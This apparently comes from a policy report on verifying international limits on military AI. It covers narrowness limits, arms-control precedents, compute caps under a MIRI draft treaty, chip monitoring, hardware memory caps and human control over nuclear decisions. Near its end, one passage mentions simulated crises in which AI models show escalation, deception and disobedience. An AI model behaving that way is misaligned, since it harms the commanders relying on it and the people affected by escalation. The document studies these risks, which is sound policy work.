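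The model otherwise supports the case for imperfect verification. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal that didn't require perfect monitoring. However strong the temptation to cheat, the inspected state could become more transparent without risk.

Real inspections also reveal things other than violations. Monitoring has to be close enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but it can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible.

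In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting the programmes could have exposed how he was protected. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen, which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's guarantee of its security.

Negotiations on the INF Treaty went better because the two sides changed what inspectors would see. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to just one missile plant, with a sensor that would not reveal the details of permitted missiles.

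Headquarters software looks more like the Iraqi case. A planning agent works with war plans, intelligence and unit locations, and an inspector watching it closely enough to judge its generality would probably see some of them. The model may also be too optimistic about AI, because monitoring in the model can miss violations but never raises a false alarm.

### Is military AI in the "dead zone"?

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* uses this trade-off to explain which technologies states have managed to control. It classifies technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see is likely to reveal more about other weapons and industries when integration is high.

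| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

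Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. States reached an agreement in only one of the five cases they place there, the unverified Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme under the convention until defectors exposed the work.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that military AI is likely to fall into the dead zone too, because its purpose is hidden in software and armies and businesses are adopting it for many tasks. A limit on generality would make detection harder, since inspectors would have to tell narrow systems from general ones as well as military systems from civilian ones.

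The historical evidence behind this forecast is broad, covering 24 technologies in 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the episodes strongly support their theory and that none contradicts it, but they did the coding themselves. Some of their coding looks generous. For example, they count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, though states may never have wanted to limit them. AI is not among the cases, and the data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of military AI does. The forecast therefore extends the theory to a kind of technology it was not tested on.

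Technologies can also enter or leave the dead zone. Satellites were easy to classify in the early 1960s, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Rockets became easier to limit. In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The two sides did agree to limits in the 1970s, which Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles themselves, which had moved into hardened silos and no longer looked like space rockets.

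Purpose-built chips could similarly make narrow military AI easier to distinguish. But armies would have to give up flexibility for the sake of an agreement, whereas the superpowers moved their missiles into silos for military reasons.

### Who decides what is adequate?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the agreement needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which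 were the ones that needed inspections.

The condition for deterrence helps explain why science couldn't settle the matter. Seismologists could estimate how much three or seven inspections would raise the chance of discovery, but they had no special knowledge of how much Soviet leaders would gain from a secret test or how much those leaders feared exposure.

Politicians can also exploit real technical doubts. A state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of a test ban used the most pessimistic assumptions about this method to argue that nobody could verify the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the method was and what would happen to a state caught using it. Opponents of a limit on AI generality would have more possible ways of cheating to cite.

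Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, gives three warnings for AI agreements. The first is that information that shows compliance tends to come mixed with secrets. The second is that better analysis tools can extract more of those secrets as well as more evidence of cheating, and an adversary can store data now and analyse it with stronger tools later. The third is that how much verification is adequate is a political decision.

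Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side cite this doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

This is plausible, but Daley offers no case in which better monitoring ended a negotiation, and in some Cold War cases it seems to have helped. According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites made the missile limits of the 1970s possible, and a well-chosen sensor helped with the INF Treaty. Both tools showed whether a state was complying without giving inspectors free access to everything nearby. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants negotiators to design for it. It would be hard to design narrowness inspections this way, because inspectors judge how general a model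 is by finding out what it can do, which is one of the things its owner most wants to hide.

States don't reliably choose stricter verification for more dangerous weapons either. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on the number of checks, the depth of access, who inspected, whether inspections were automatic, whether the agreement provided for satellites and other national intelligence, and how much of a weapon's life the checks covered. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. The two START treaties they list and the INF Treaty all scored above 50, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored less than 19, lower than the Open Skies Treaty, which allows surveillance flights and scored about 36.

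Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks because they had similar power and similar reasons to want them. If so, a limit on generality would have a better chance between two rivals with roughly equal AI programmes than among many states. Wan and colleagues also conclude that reporting requirements would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems or training data. But a limit on generality would probably need that deep access.

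The scores are weak evidence. They came from a two-day research event at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University, and they depend on weights the researchers chose. They also measure the design of an agreement, not whether states obeyed it. The bans on military bases in Antarctica and on nuclear weapons on the seabed scored even lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Lamberth and Scharre count both as successes. The Antarctic ban probably held more because a base there had little value than because of inspections. New START scored about 57, yet Russia suspended its participation.

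### Restraint without inspectors

Some agreements work with little or no formal verification. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require states to be open about destroying their stocks but don't require inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a treaty's legal status matters little and that states comply mainly because they fear their rivals will respond in kind. They cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that reciprocity was central to compliance with the laws of war and that unilateral restraint was rare.

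Norms could therefore help sustain a narrowness limit, particularly if officers already distrust general models and would rather not use them. But reciprocity requires each side to see what the other is doing. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities. This restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return. Both sides could see which cities had been hit. A general model that helps plan an offensive leaves no such evidence, so a rival might not know that a violation had occurred. It might also suspect a violation that never happened and abandon its own restraint.

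Another approach relies on force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and in extreme cases bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty to halt AI development would be "toothless" without verification, and that states would break it unless they feared force.

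Sabotage could make even a late discovery useful, because it can destroy what the cheater has gained. This works best against a huge training project in a known data centre. A military that breaks a narrowness limit may already have copies of its general model in many places, and a threat to bomb a headquarters over its planning software would be hard to believe in peacetime. Sabotage also makes false alarms much more dangerous, since a mistaken accusation would lead to an attack instead of another inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to help states distinguish threatening projects from data centres that run ordinary consumer services. Their scheme would work better with verification of large AI projects, rather than of whether each military system is narrow.

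### When deterrence could rescue a narrowness limit

Deterrence is most likely to work where a general model offers little military advantage over the narrow systems the limit allows. This may be true of some weapons. If a narrow classifier finds missile launchers about as well as a general model, an army has little reason to risk exposure by cheating. A general model is likely to offer a larger advantage in headquarters, where the work is varied and hard to predict. A state can also change software fastest there, and inspectors would see its most sensitive secrets.

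The limit would also need several checks that fail for different reasons and rarely flag compliant states, and governments willing to impose a penalty when a check finds a violation. It is hard to say how many checks would be enough, because nobody has measured how often inspectors would recognise a general system in a real arsenal. A state could reduce the danger of sudden cheating by keeping its forces ready to cope with a rival that broke the limit, because the rival would then gain less. But if the best preparation were a general model ready to load, both sides would be preparing the kind of sudden violation that the agreement was meant to prevent.

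Researchers could test one of the most important assumptions fairly cheaply by giving a general planning agent to staff officers who had used only narrow tools and measuring how long their plans took to improve. If improvement took months, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing the preparations, but if it took an afternoon, monthly inspections would nearly always come too late.

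## Are limits on computing power easier to verify, and do they reach military systems?

Inspectors could check a limit on computing power by counting chips and arithmetic operations, whereas a narrowness limit requires them to judge what a model can do. A limit on computing power is a proxy limit, which restricts something observable in place of the thing that matters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they propose limiting the computation used in training.

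States could ban any training run above a set number of operations (FLOP). They could allow such runs but require governments to declare them. Or they could cap the processor, memory or battery inside a weapon so that the weapon can't run a general model. A declaration rule is probably the easiest to accept, since a state that complies gives up only some secrecy. But it requires nearly the same inspections as a ban, because the verifier still has to look for undeclared runs.

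### Why chips are easier to monitor than models

A model is easy to copy, but every chip has to be made, shipped, powered and cooled. Harack and colleagues therefore consider chips easier to control than AI's other main inputs, data and algorithms. Few firms can make the most advanced chips. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips also need.

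Large collections of chips are hard to hide. One H100, an NVIDIA chip often used as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can photograph the power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

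The supply of chips is also less tightly controlled than the list of firms suggests. China has begun to make its own AI chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. Harack and colleagues write that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

Even a perfect count of chips would reveal only how much computing a state could do. A state can use the same chips to forecast the weather, run a chatbot or train a targeting model, and satellite images can't show which of these it is doing.

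### From counting chips to checking what they did

Verification would begin with finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises states to track chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' sales records with each state's declarations, visit the sites and install cameras to confirm that no chips leave. They might also check a chip's location by having it answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the answers from somewhere else.

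Nuclear inspectors already work from lists of this kind, in which states itemise the nuclear material at each facility for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers an equivalent inventory of data-centre hardware sound in concept but not very feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

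Inspectors would then confirm that the hardware matches the declaration. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about this because a visitor to a data centre sees racks and cables but not the secrets in the chips. They advise states to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors would not see that equipment either. The main difficulty is the number of chips, which already runs into the millions. Inspectors could examine each site thoroughly once, then return only for repairs, challenges and random checks.

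The next step is to record what the chips do. While a job runs, trusted hardware would issue cryptographic commitments to the program, data and model, and the army would keep the files. Months later, the verifier could pick jobs at random, and the army would have to produce files that match the commitments.

Software in a neutral, jointly guarded data centre could then rerun part of a job, compare the result with the record, count the operations and release only its verdict. The verifier could also supply tests kept secret from the army. Harack and colleagues point out that Vaynman and Volpe did not examine privacy-preserving tools like these when they judged AI agreements politically infeasible. If the tools worked, inspectors would learn much less about secrets unrelated to compliance. Daley's warning about stored data would still apply to any records that left the building.

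Inspectors could check compliance without understanding every job by showing that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation, a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, or 32 chip-years. A centre with 10,000 H100s could do the same work in about 28 hours, which is 0.32 per cent of a year. To rule out even one such run in a year, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the centre's chip time.

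Random checks could still deter cheating. If an army disguised a 28-hour run as other work, 100 checks at random times in the year would have about a 27 per cent chance of catching it, and 1,000 checks about 96 per cent. These figures assume that a check always exposes a false record, which nobody has shown.

A simpler approach would make the chips unsuitable for training. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the weights, but a group of chips running a finished language model only needs to send out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other while limiting the group to a slow link with the outside. Scher and Thiergart think states could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code, which would make it attractive to a military. The limit would stop working if researchers found efficient ways to train over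 slow links. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper suggests developing chips that can only run models. It notes that the chips now sold for this purpose would probably be inefficient at training, but that a determined state might train on them anyway.

### What exists and what is still missing

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce commitments that a rival could trust. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that hides data during processing and lets the chip certify which program it ran. The other adds new hardware to the data centre's network to produce commitments covering all the traffic that passes through it. Both need the neutral data centre, and a state could use them together so that a cheater would have to defeat two different systems.

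*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. Two closely resemble the routes that Harack and colleagues propose. The other four are power meters and other analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work.

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which program and model a chip ran | Confidential computing on some leading chips | Protection against a state that has physical control of the chip |
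| Devices on the network | Data passing between chips | Mature networking and encryption technology | A device both sides trust, and a way to match its records to declared jobs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity fits the records | Some possibly suitable sensors | Reliable estimates of how much power honest work should use |
| Staff and spies | Undeclared chips or jobs | Established methods | Evidence of how well they work against a determined state |

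*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about the layers that rely on people, because a state could give its secret work to a few loyal employees. A military could do this more easily than a company, since it already vets its staff for loyalty and can punish them for talking.

Adding new security features to chips would also be difficult. NVIDIA or another leading designer might have to take part, and replacing the world's existing chips would take years. A rival could suspect that the designer had hidden something in the chip, and Harack and colleagues say nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Network devices don't need such advanced manufacturing, so rival states could build them together in an older factory.

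Nobody has yet built this equipment, and expert guesses about how long it would take vary. Harack and colleagues think states could build and install external devices in as little as several months of focused effort. Scher and Thiergart expect engineers could design and test one version, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for features that would let states govern chips remotely despite a determined rival, but they had seen no significant progress by late 2025.

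Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they review need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. This is encouraging for civilian data centres. A military, however, is less likely to let foreign inspectors stay beside its servers while the technology is developed.

The proposals also apply to different scales of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A cap of 10²⁴ is about 16 times lower, and 1,000 H100s could exceed it in 12 days. States might therefore develop good verification for frontier models years before they could check a cap low enough to matter for smaller military models.

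### A ban at 10²⁴ operations

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be allowed if inspectors approved and monitored them, and smaller runs would need no approval. Models that existed before the agreement could stay in use, but developers could use no more than 10²³ operations to train each one further.

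The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its technical body's decisions. All clusters larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would move into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

MIRI expects governments to adopt all this in stages. Under its plan, the two countries begin with voluntary transparency. Then, before any binding caps, they notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, including where the data centres are and what hardware they use.

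The draft allows research on specific applications and encourages narrow systems. Its technical body could exempt projects such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the limits, including the ban above 10²⁴. This suggests the drafters expect some narrow systems to need very large training runs. Military systems are not on the list of exemptions, although the body's director could add other activities he or she judged safe. An American request to train a large targeting system would then depend on China not using its veto.

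Monitoring training runs would also give outsiders access to military data. If the US Navy wanted to train a sonar classifier with more than 10²² operations, it would have to give the treaty's staff supervised access to all its recordings and get approval for the run from Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft does allow more automatic checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive facilities, though these are where a rival would most expect cheating. Scher and colleagues hope that these lighter checks will make the agreement acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, but warn that unequal treatment could look unfair.

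The draft would do little about general models that militaries already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many are public. An army could keep using them after the agreement took effect, and would not need a monitored facility to do so. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open general model, has about 120 billion weights, which take up roughly 60 gigabytes at half a byte each. The weights fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 chip, so a headquarters could run several copies without reaching the 16-chip threshold.

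At the same time, the draft might cover some weapons by accident. It treats AI chips kept in one place as a single cluster, whether or not they work together. Read literally, it would make any depot with more than 320 drones a monitored facility if each drone carried a chip one-twentieth as fast as an H100. Negotiators could easily add an exception, but they would have to decide how to stop a state from using it to hide a data centre.

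### Secret and movable data centres

An undeclared military data centre would escape the cameras, the logs and the neutral facility. Scher and colleagues doubt that states run large secret data centres today, but think this may change as governments recognise how much AI matters. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run in 12 days. Its chips alone would draw about 700 kilowatts, which a large military base could probably conceal within its normal electricity use. If China has up to a million smuggled H100s, an inventory that missed 1% of them would leave enough for up to ten such sites.

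States also have a legitimate reason to conceal military data centres, because an enemy could target a declared location. The MIRI draft would deliberately increase this risk by gathering chips in places that inspectors can reach within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport, partly so that other states could disable the chips if their owner broke the agreement. If an army relied on those chips in wartime, its enemy would know where to attack them.

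As a compromise, Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, though they don't offer a finished design. Both sides would inspect a container and install monitoring equipment, and the army would then move it to an undisclosed location, so the verifier would know what was inside but not where it was. The equipment would have to report the container's activity without revealing its position, perhaps by storing records for the army to deliver later, and detect tampering during the months when no inspector could visit. Movable containers could also make spying less useful, because declared and illegal containers couldn't easily be told apart in satellite images.

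### Does less training mean less ability?

A cap on training compute is useful only while a model's ability depends closely on the amount of compute used to train it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers improve their algorithms.

GPT-4 shows what this means for a fixed cap. Its training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes it as the first model above 10²⁵. A 10²⁴ run uses a twentieth as much. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the smaller run catches up after

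ln 20 / ln *g* years.

With *g* at 3, this takes 2.7 years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 10²⁴ run would have matched it by about the end of 2025. It would take 1.7 years if efficiency grew sixfold each year, and 4.3 years if it doubled each year. At the threefold rate, a 10²⁴ run in late 2026 would be equivalent to nearly 5 × 10²⁵ operations with early-2023 methods, more than twice what GPT-4 used.

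The threefold yearly rate is an average over past language models and may not hold for the next few years or for other kinds of AI. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, nearly two years of average progress. One recent model, the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, suggests that a rate of about three is at least plausible. It used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of GPT-4's total, and Scher and colleagues describe it as near the state of the art as late as August 2025.

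To hold ability constant, negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap. At the threefold rate, a ban set at 10²⁴ would have to drop to 10²² after about four years, and the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would fall below one H100 after three years. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors might eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

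This is why their draft also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They expect interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to reveal violations, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. But a small team in a classified laboratory would be much harder to find than a data centre. The cap is easier to verify than a narrowness limit partly because the draft covers research, which is harder to check, with a separate ban.

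Developers can also improve a model without more training by using more computation each time it runs. A planning agent might write long chains of reasoning, or draft a hundred plans and test each in a simulation before recommending one. A training cap doesn't restrict this. Scher and colleagues regard the trend as a risk to their agreement and say that it is much easier to verify whether a state is training a new model than whether it is using an old one dangerously. Monitoring what people use a model for falls under limits on deployment.

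Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large model's answers to many questions, creates another gap. Suppose an army built a compact staff assistant by training a general model with 8 billion weights on 10 billion tokens (word fragments) generated by a larger model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token, or about 5 × 10²⁰ operations in this case. That is a twentieth of the amount that triggers monitoring in the MIRI draft. The draft counts computation that adjusts a model's weights, so it apparently would not count the computation used to generate the text. The small model would probably not match the larger one on everything, but it might be good enough for one headquarters.

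Some real systems show where a cap would separate narrow models from general ones.

| System | Type | Approximate training operations | New run under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | Narrow | 3 × 10¹⁸ | No oversight |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program | Narrow | 3 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| GPT-3 | General | 3 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| Llama 3 8B, a small language model | General | 7 × 10²³ | Monitored |
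| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B | General | 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| GPT-4 | General | 2 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

Scher and colleagues give the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B. The first four figures are rough calculations from published details. For example, GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations by the same rule of thumb.

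Training an ordinary image classifier takes about 3,000 times less computation than the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations. An army that trained only such classifiers would not need to exceed the threshold, so monitoring could provide useful evidence that it was not training its own general models. Above the threshold, some narrow systems need as much computation as general ones. AlphaGo Zero needed about as much as GPT-3 because it played millions of games against itself, and a military program that learned air combat in simulation might also need a lot. A cap that banned GPT-3 would therefore also ban AlphaGo Zero, while a cap at 10²⁴ would allow Llama 3 8B, which is general and small enough to run on a good laptop.

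### Could a weapon be too weak to run a general model?

A limit on the hardware inside a weapon would not depend on who trained the model or when. Inspectors would compare the most computing power the device could deliver with the least that a forbidden function requires. If the device fell short, they would not need to see its software.

Suppose a rule forbids running a general language model but permits finding missile launchers with a classifier like ResNet-50. The classifier performs about 8 billion operations per picture, so at 30 pictures a second it needs a processor that can do 240 billion operations a second. A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token it produces. With 8 billion weights, that is 16 billion operations per token, so the same processor could in principle produce 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A limit on processor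 speed therefore could not rule out the language model without also ruling out the classifier. A limit on electrical power would have much the same weakness, and a drone's motors usually need far more power than a small computer.

Memory separates them much better. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, which fit into 26 megabytes at one byte each. The language model needs about 4 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, roughly 150 times as much. A limit of 100 megabytes would leave room for a larger classifier and exclude the language model. The limit would have to cover storage as well as working memory, because otherwise a device could slowly load the model from storage piece by piece.

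Inspectors could pick devices at random from an army's stock, identify every memory chip and add up the capacity. Breaking the limit later would take more work than a software update, because technicians would have to open each weapon. An army with 10,000 drones would have to buy and fit 10,000 larger memory modules, and its suppliers and technicians would know about it. Plug-in modules would be much quicker to replace, so negotiators might insist that manufacturers solder the memory in place.

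However, negotiators would have to keep lowering the memory limit as better algorithms and distillation shrink general models. Several drones could also split one model if their radio links were fast enough. Armies would also object, because a tight limit would block better classifiers, detailed maps and other uses of memory that have nothing to do with general AI.

The inspection would also expose parts of the design. The processor's speed indicates how quickly the weapon can react and how detailed its pictures can be. Memory limits how many kinds of target the weapon can recognise, and knowing that limit would help an enemy design decoys. Battery capacity shows how long the weapon can wait over a battlefield, and spare connectors may reveal planned upgrades. Harack and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have reduced such exposure by covering parts of a weapon or measuring only its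 outside. Similarly, inspectors could examine the computing module with the sensors and radio covered, but they would have to trust that the covered parts contained no extra memory. This is a serious weakness because a memory chip can be smaller than a fingernail.

A hardware cap suits small, cheap weapons with one job. A warship or large combat aircraft has the space and electricity for a powerful computer and many uses for one, so its owner could not easily claim that it can't run a general model, and certainly could not claim this about a headquarters.

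### Does computing power predict military risk?

Fujimoto and Benz offer a different argument for limits on computing power. They accept that such limits are contentious for general-purpose AI because of possible harm to innovation, privacy and competition, but propose applying them only to military AI. They hypothesise that growth in computing power is more strongly related to specific risks there than elsewhere. If they are right, a cap might reduce those risks even without separating narrow systems from general ones.

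They present no evidence for this and call for experiments to test it. Researchers would measure how the allocation of computing power affects the abilities involved in autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the effect proved strong, states could build a tamper-resistant system to monitor the computation that goes into military AI, much as they monitor nuclear activity.

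The hypothesis seems more plausible for planning than for weapons. A planner that uses more computation can evaluate more moves and replies, so its influence on a commander may well grow. A munition's danger depends more on its explosive, its rules for attacking and the number launched. A munition with a small classifier that often confuses civilians with soldiers could kill more people by mistake than one with a larger, more accurate classifier, so a cap on computing power might even increase that risk. Fujimoto and Benz also report Kissinger and Allison's view that AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, whereas nuclear weapons require large infrastructure. To the extent that this is true of military AI, computing power would be harder to monitor and a weaker guide to risk.

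Researchers could test part of the hypothesis by repeating the simulated crises with models from the same family that differ mainly in training compute, and by varying how long each model may reason before it acts, to see whether escalation, deception and disobedience increase with computation. The experiments that Fujimoto and Benz review were not designed to measure this, though one found that better reasoning did not make models safer. If the dangerous behaviour depends mostly on a model's instructions and the powers its users give it, a small model with the same instructions and powers could be as dangerous as a large one, and a cap on compute would do little to prevent the behaviour.

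## Are limits on where and for what AI is deployed easier to verify?

If the danger of a military model depends mostly on the job and the powers its users give it, states could limit those directly. A deployment limit lets a military own any model but restricts where and for what it may use one. States might keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They might ban its use in a named theatre, such as a disputed strait, or against a named kind of target, such as early-warning satellites. They might allow general models in data centres but never on weapons.

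Some of these rules cover which machines run a model, and inspectors may be able to check that in data centres within a few years. Others cover what officers use the model's answers for, which is much harder to check. The rule with the most political support, on nuclear weapons, is mainly about use.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear decisions

After US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary echoed the point, and describes the statement as the first of its kind between the two countries. The White House wording does not define "decision" or "human control", and it mentions no way to check either. It was also unclear whether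 more talks would follow. Official nuclear arms talks had stalled, and the two governments' first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva that May, had apparently not covered nuclear decisions.

A decision to launch comes near the end of a chain. Sensors pick up a flash of heat, analysts or software judge whether it is a missile, planners draw up options, a leader chooses one, and a network carries the order. The wording that Biden and Xi affirmed covers only the leader's choice. A president with a few minutes to act and no information except an AI system's assessment that an attack is under way would still be making the decision. Either country could therefore automate nearly everything before that point without violating what it affirmed.

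Britain and France use broader language, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which seems to include the analysis of warning data. Both pairs of statements appear in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025), a resolution on nuclear command systems. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which the systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

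The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. States would report on their policies voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that both countries opposed the resolution. The text quoted a promise the United States itself had made, but the US vote doesn't prove that it had dropped the principle, since the resolution also covers whole command systems and ties the issue to nuclear disarmament.

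More states endorsed the principle in 2026. In October, India told a UN committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges @UN Disarmament Debate*, 2026). At a conference in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*, 2026).

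Outsiders can check very little about a state's limits on AI in nuclear command. Anyone can read a published doctrine, but it only records what a government says it does. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines but not the software that sorts warning data. A defector or an intercepted exercise might reveal more, though no state can count on either. Lamberth and Scharre likewise doubt that an adversary could see such limits at all.

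Inspectors could verify more if the inspected state cooperated. For example, a state might show that no launch order can leave a command post until a person turns a key that no computer can operate. A key switch is easier to inspect than an AI model. However, the inspection would also show a rival how orders reach the nuclear forces, and perhaps how to block them. It would not show whether the person turning the key had relied on a machine's advice.

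American plans would make the boundary harder to draw. In the Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, AI helps commanders make sense of incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. Information for nuclear commanders could then pass through software built for conventional war, and an inspector would have to trace it through both systems. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, so negotiators can't add questions about software to its inspections.

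States may follow the narrowest version of the rule with hardly any verification, because few leaders want to hand this decision to AI. A government might be tempted if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. Even then, it would have reason to announce its automatic system, since a secret system can't deter an attack. Leaders are much more tempted to use AI in warning and planning, because faster analysis gives them more time to think. States are therefore most likely to comply with the part of the rule that restricts them least.

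### Why deployment is harder to govern than development

Harack and colleagues give four reasons why regulating the use of models is generally harder than regulating how developers build them.

One obstacle is that people use models for so many purposes, in so many places and on so many kinds of equipment that it is very difficult to write and enforce rules that suit every case. A military may train a large model once, in one data centre, and thousands of its staff can then put it to different uses on the same day.

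Verifiers also need to see more sensitive information. A planning model's training data may be secret, but much of it describes past operations, while the questions officers type into the model show what they intend to do next.

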